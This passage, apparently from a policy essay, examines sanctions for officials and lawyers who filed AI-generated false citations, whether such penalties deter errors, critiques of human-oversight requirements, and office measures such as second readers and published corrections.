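The reprimand of the patent lawyer Brian Mitchell is the clearest example of a sanction for failing to check. He cooperated fully, and the trial court did not sanction him. According to the National Law Review, the US patent office still reprimanded him in July 2026 for submitting AI-generated material without verifying it. His false citations were to the patent's own record, and the office warned others that AI errors are not limited to outside sources such as case law. That warning also matters to officials summarising a file they already have.

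The Justice Department's ethics watchdog, the Office of Professional Responsibility, announced its two referrals for possible discipline on 17 November 2026. Only the one that matches Renfer's case concerns false text. According to Raw Story, the other lawyer breached a protective order by uploading documents to a public AI program, which the office called "reckless".

Both cases went to the Justice Department's Professional Misconduct Review Unit, which is an early step. The unit can make recommendations to state bars, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026). But AILA (2026), an association of immigration lawyers, quotes the department's statement that "most State bars do not take additional action" after its referrals. The department suggested that some bars don't consider a case worth their resources and that others consider its internal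 discipline sufficient.

### Whether sanctions deter

Law360 reports that Judge Numbers thought sanctions against Renfer were necessary for prevention, but there is little evidence on whether sanctions prevent false citations. Charlotin's database kept growing by about five cases a day through much of 2026, while newspapers were reporting that courts were punishing lawyers, so sanctions had not stopped the problem. We can't tell from the database how many false citations there would have been without sanctions, because chatbot use was probably growing too, and most of the cases involve people who have no law licence to lose.

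The best experimental evidence comes from Shaw and Nave, who found that people given a bonus and immediate feedback overrode a chatbot's wrong answers about twice as often. A bar referral eleven months after the brief is a very different incentive, because it comes too late for anyone to learn from it which of today's citations are false.

The chance of an investigation also matters. The Justice Department's ethics office had 18 full-time staff and received 2,081 complaints in fiscal 2026, according to CBS News' *Professional misconduct complaints against DOJ officials have increased by more than 50%*. It opened 33 inquiries and ten full investigations. It completed nine of the ten investigations and found misconduct in all nine. In fiscal 2025 it opened seven investigations, the fewest in two decades, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *At Trump's DOJ, watchdogs gutted as misconduct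 complaints soar*.

Ten investigations for 2,081 complaints is about one in 200. The complaints concern every kind of misconduct and many may be unfounded, so this rate doesn't measure the risk for a lawyer who files a false citation. Judges can also impose sanctions themselves, as Numbers did, but these figures give a government lawyer little reason to fear the ethics office.

Publicity might also deter people, though privacy law limits it. The DOJ Office of Professional Responsibility's *Investigative Summaries* leave out names to comply with the Privacy Act. Colleagues can still learn what a lawyer did wrong, which may be more useful than knowing who did it.

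To test whether a penalty deters errors, researchers would need to compare similar courts or agencies that adopted one at different times, and look up every citation in a random sample of their documents from before and after. Counting only reported errors wouldn't show whether the penalty changed how many errors people made or how many were caught.

### Objections and replies

Each premise of the general argument suggests an objection to relying on the signer.

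Requiring officials to check a language model's output doesn't reduce the number of plausible falsehoods the model produces. The official who signs often had no say in which tool the agency bought. If the agency chooses one that gets 5% of claims wrong instead of 1%, the official has five times as many errors to catch. Supporters of personal responsibility can sensibly reply that the agency should answer for choosing the tool and the official for using it, but most of the sanctions so far have fallen on the user.

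People also tend to accept what a system gives them. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are largely unable to do the oversight the policies require. He argued that such policies can even do harm, because promising a human check makes a faulty system look acceptable. One specialist in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea".

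Much of Green's evidence concerns algorithms that predict things, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Officials can't check these predictions by looking something up, the way they can check that a court case exists. His objection is therefore weak against a duty to check that sources exist and quotations match. It is much stronger against a duty to "review" a summary or recommendation, where officials have to notice what is missing or wrong without being told where to look.

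A penalty can make an official want to check, but it can't give them more time before a deadline. In the earlier example, an official with two hours left could check only 20 of 60 citations, which left 2.1 false ones on average. Doubling the penalty would change only who gets the blame, and the same number of false citations would remain.

The reply is that the official doesn't have to send the report out as it is. If the official picks 20 citations at random, checks them and cuts the other 40 along with the claims that rest on them, the expected number of false citations falls to

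20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1

A personal penalty gives the official a reason to do this, or to insist on an extension. But it works only for people who control the length and the deadline. A junior official whose manager wants all 60 citations by five o'clock can be responsible for errors they have no power to prevent.

Finally, the checks that remain often miss errors, and a signature can hide this. The Los Angeles Times reports that the State Bar of California has charged a Los Angeles lawyer with misconduct over a brief in a trademark case. When the court questioned his citations, he wrote that he had "independently verified" the content, but he later admitted that he could not verify that one of the cases existed. The State Bar Court had not ruled on the charges at the time of the report, but the exchange shows why an assurance can't replace a record of which sources somebody opened.

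In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take misplaced blame for its failures, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. She named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems they were using.

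The government cases only partly fit Elish's account. South Africa's government suspended officials over documents that senior people had also handled, and Judge Neals attributed his false citations to an intern. But the chief constable of West Midlands Police retired after the false football match came to light, and the Crown Prosecution Service apologised to the court as an organisation. Renfer's case fits badly because the judge found that he had time, chose the tool himself and then misled the court. Chiara Gallese came closer to Elish's view when she criticised ENISA. She wrote that "the problem isn't skill. It's the process", and noted that the agency had no mandatory verification step.

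### What an office can do

An office can change the conditions under which people check information, as well as the penalty for not checking. The evidence for such measures is mostly indirect, because it comes from laboratories and hospitals.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Time reserved for checking | In one experiment, people who started with a chatbot opened hardly more documents when they had three times as long |
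| A named second reader | Hospital studies of double-checking, with mixed results |
| Source files submitted with the draft | Original passages misled people less than a model's explanation when the model was wrong |
| Limits on use for certain tasks | People without AI avoided its errors but did worse overall in one experiment |
| Published corrections | No direct evidence from these experiments |

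Time reserved for checking probably works only if it comes with a specific task, such as opening the source for every claim that supports the recommendation. A manager can help protect this time by setting one deadline for the draft and another for the checked version.

The second reader needs to be named on the file and have access to the sources. If the drafter has to submit each cited page with the relevant sentence marked, an invented study becomes hard to include, and the second reader can check a quotation against its source in seconds. The drafter might still mark a real sentence that seems to support the claim and leave out the paragraph that contradicts it.

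Limits on use make sense where the official's own account matters or where nobody can check the result in time. British police forces, for example, have paused the use of generative AI for court statements. Staff subject to such limits lose the time that the tool would have saved, and they may use unapproved chatbots if they consider a ban unreasonable.

Published corrections help people who have already relied on a document. If an office replaces the file without notice, someone who copied an invented study from the first version may never learn that it was invented. A correction should state what was false and whether it affected the conclusion. Over time, a public list of corrections would show which kinds of document contain errors most often. However, an office that looks hard for its own errors will appear worse than one that doesn't look.

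Green proposed that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An experiment is needed to establish whether a second reader's signature reduced errors, because a checklist can confirm only that the reader signed.

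Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 10% of an agency's reports contain a false reference, and requiring source files would halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, auditors would need to check every reference in about 430 reports with the requirement and 430 without. Few single offices publish that many reports in a year, so the trial would probably have to cover several departments.
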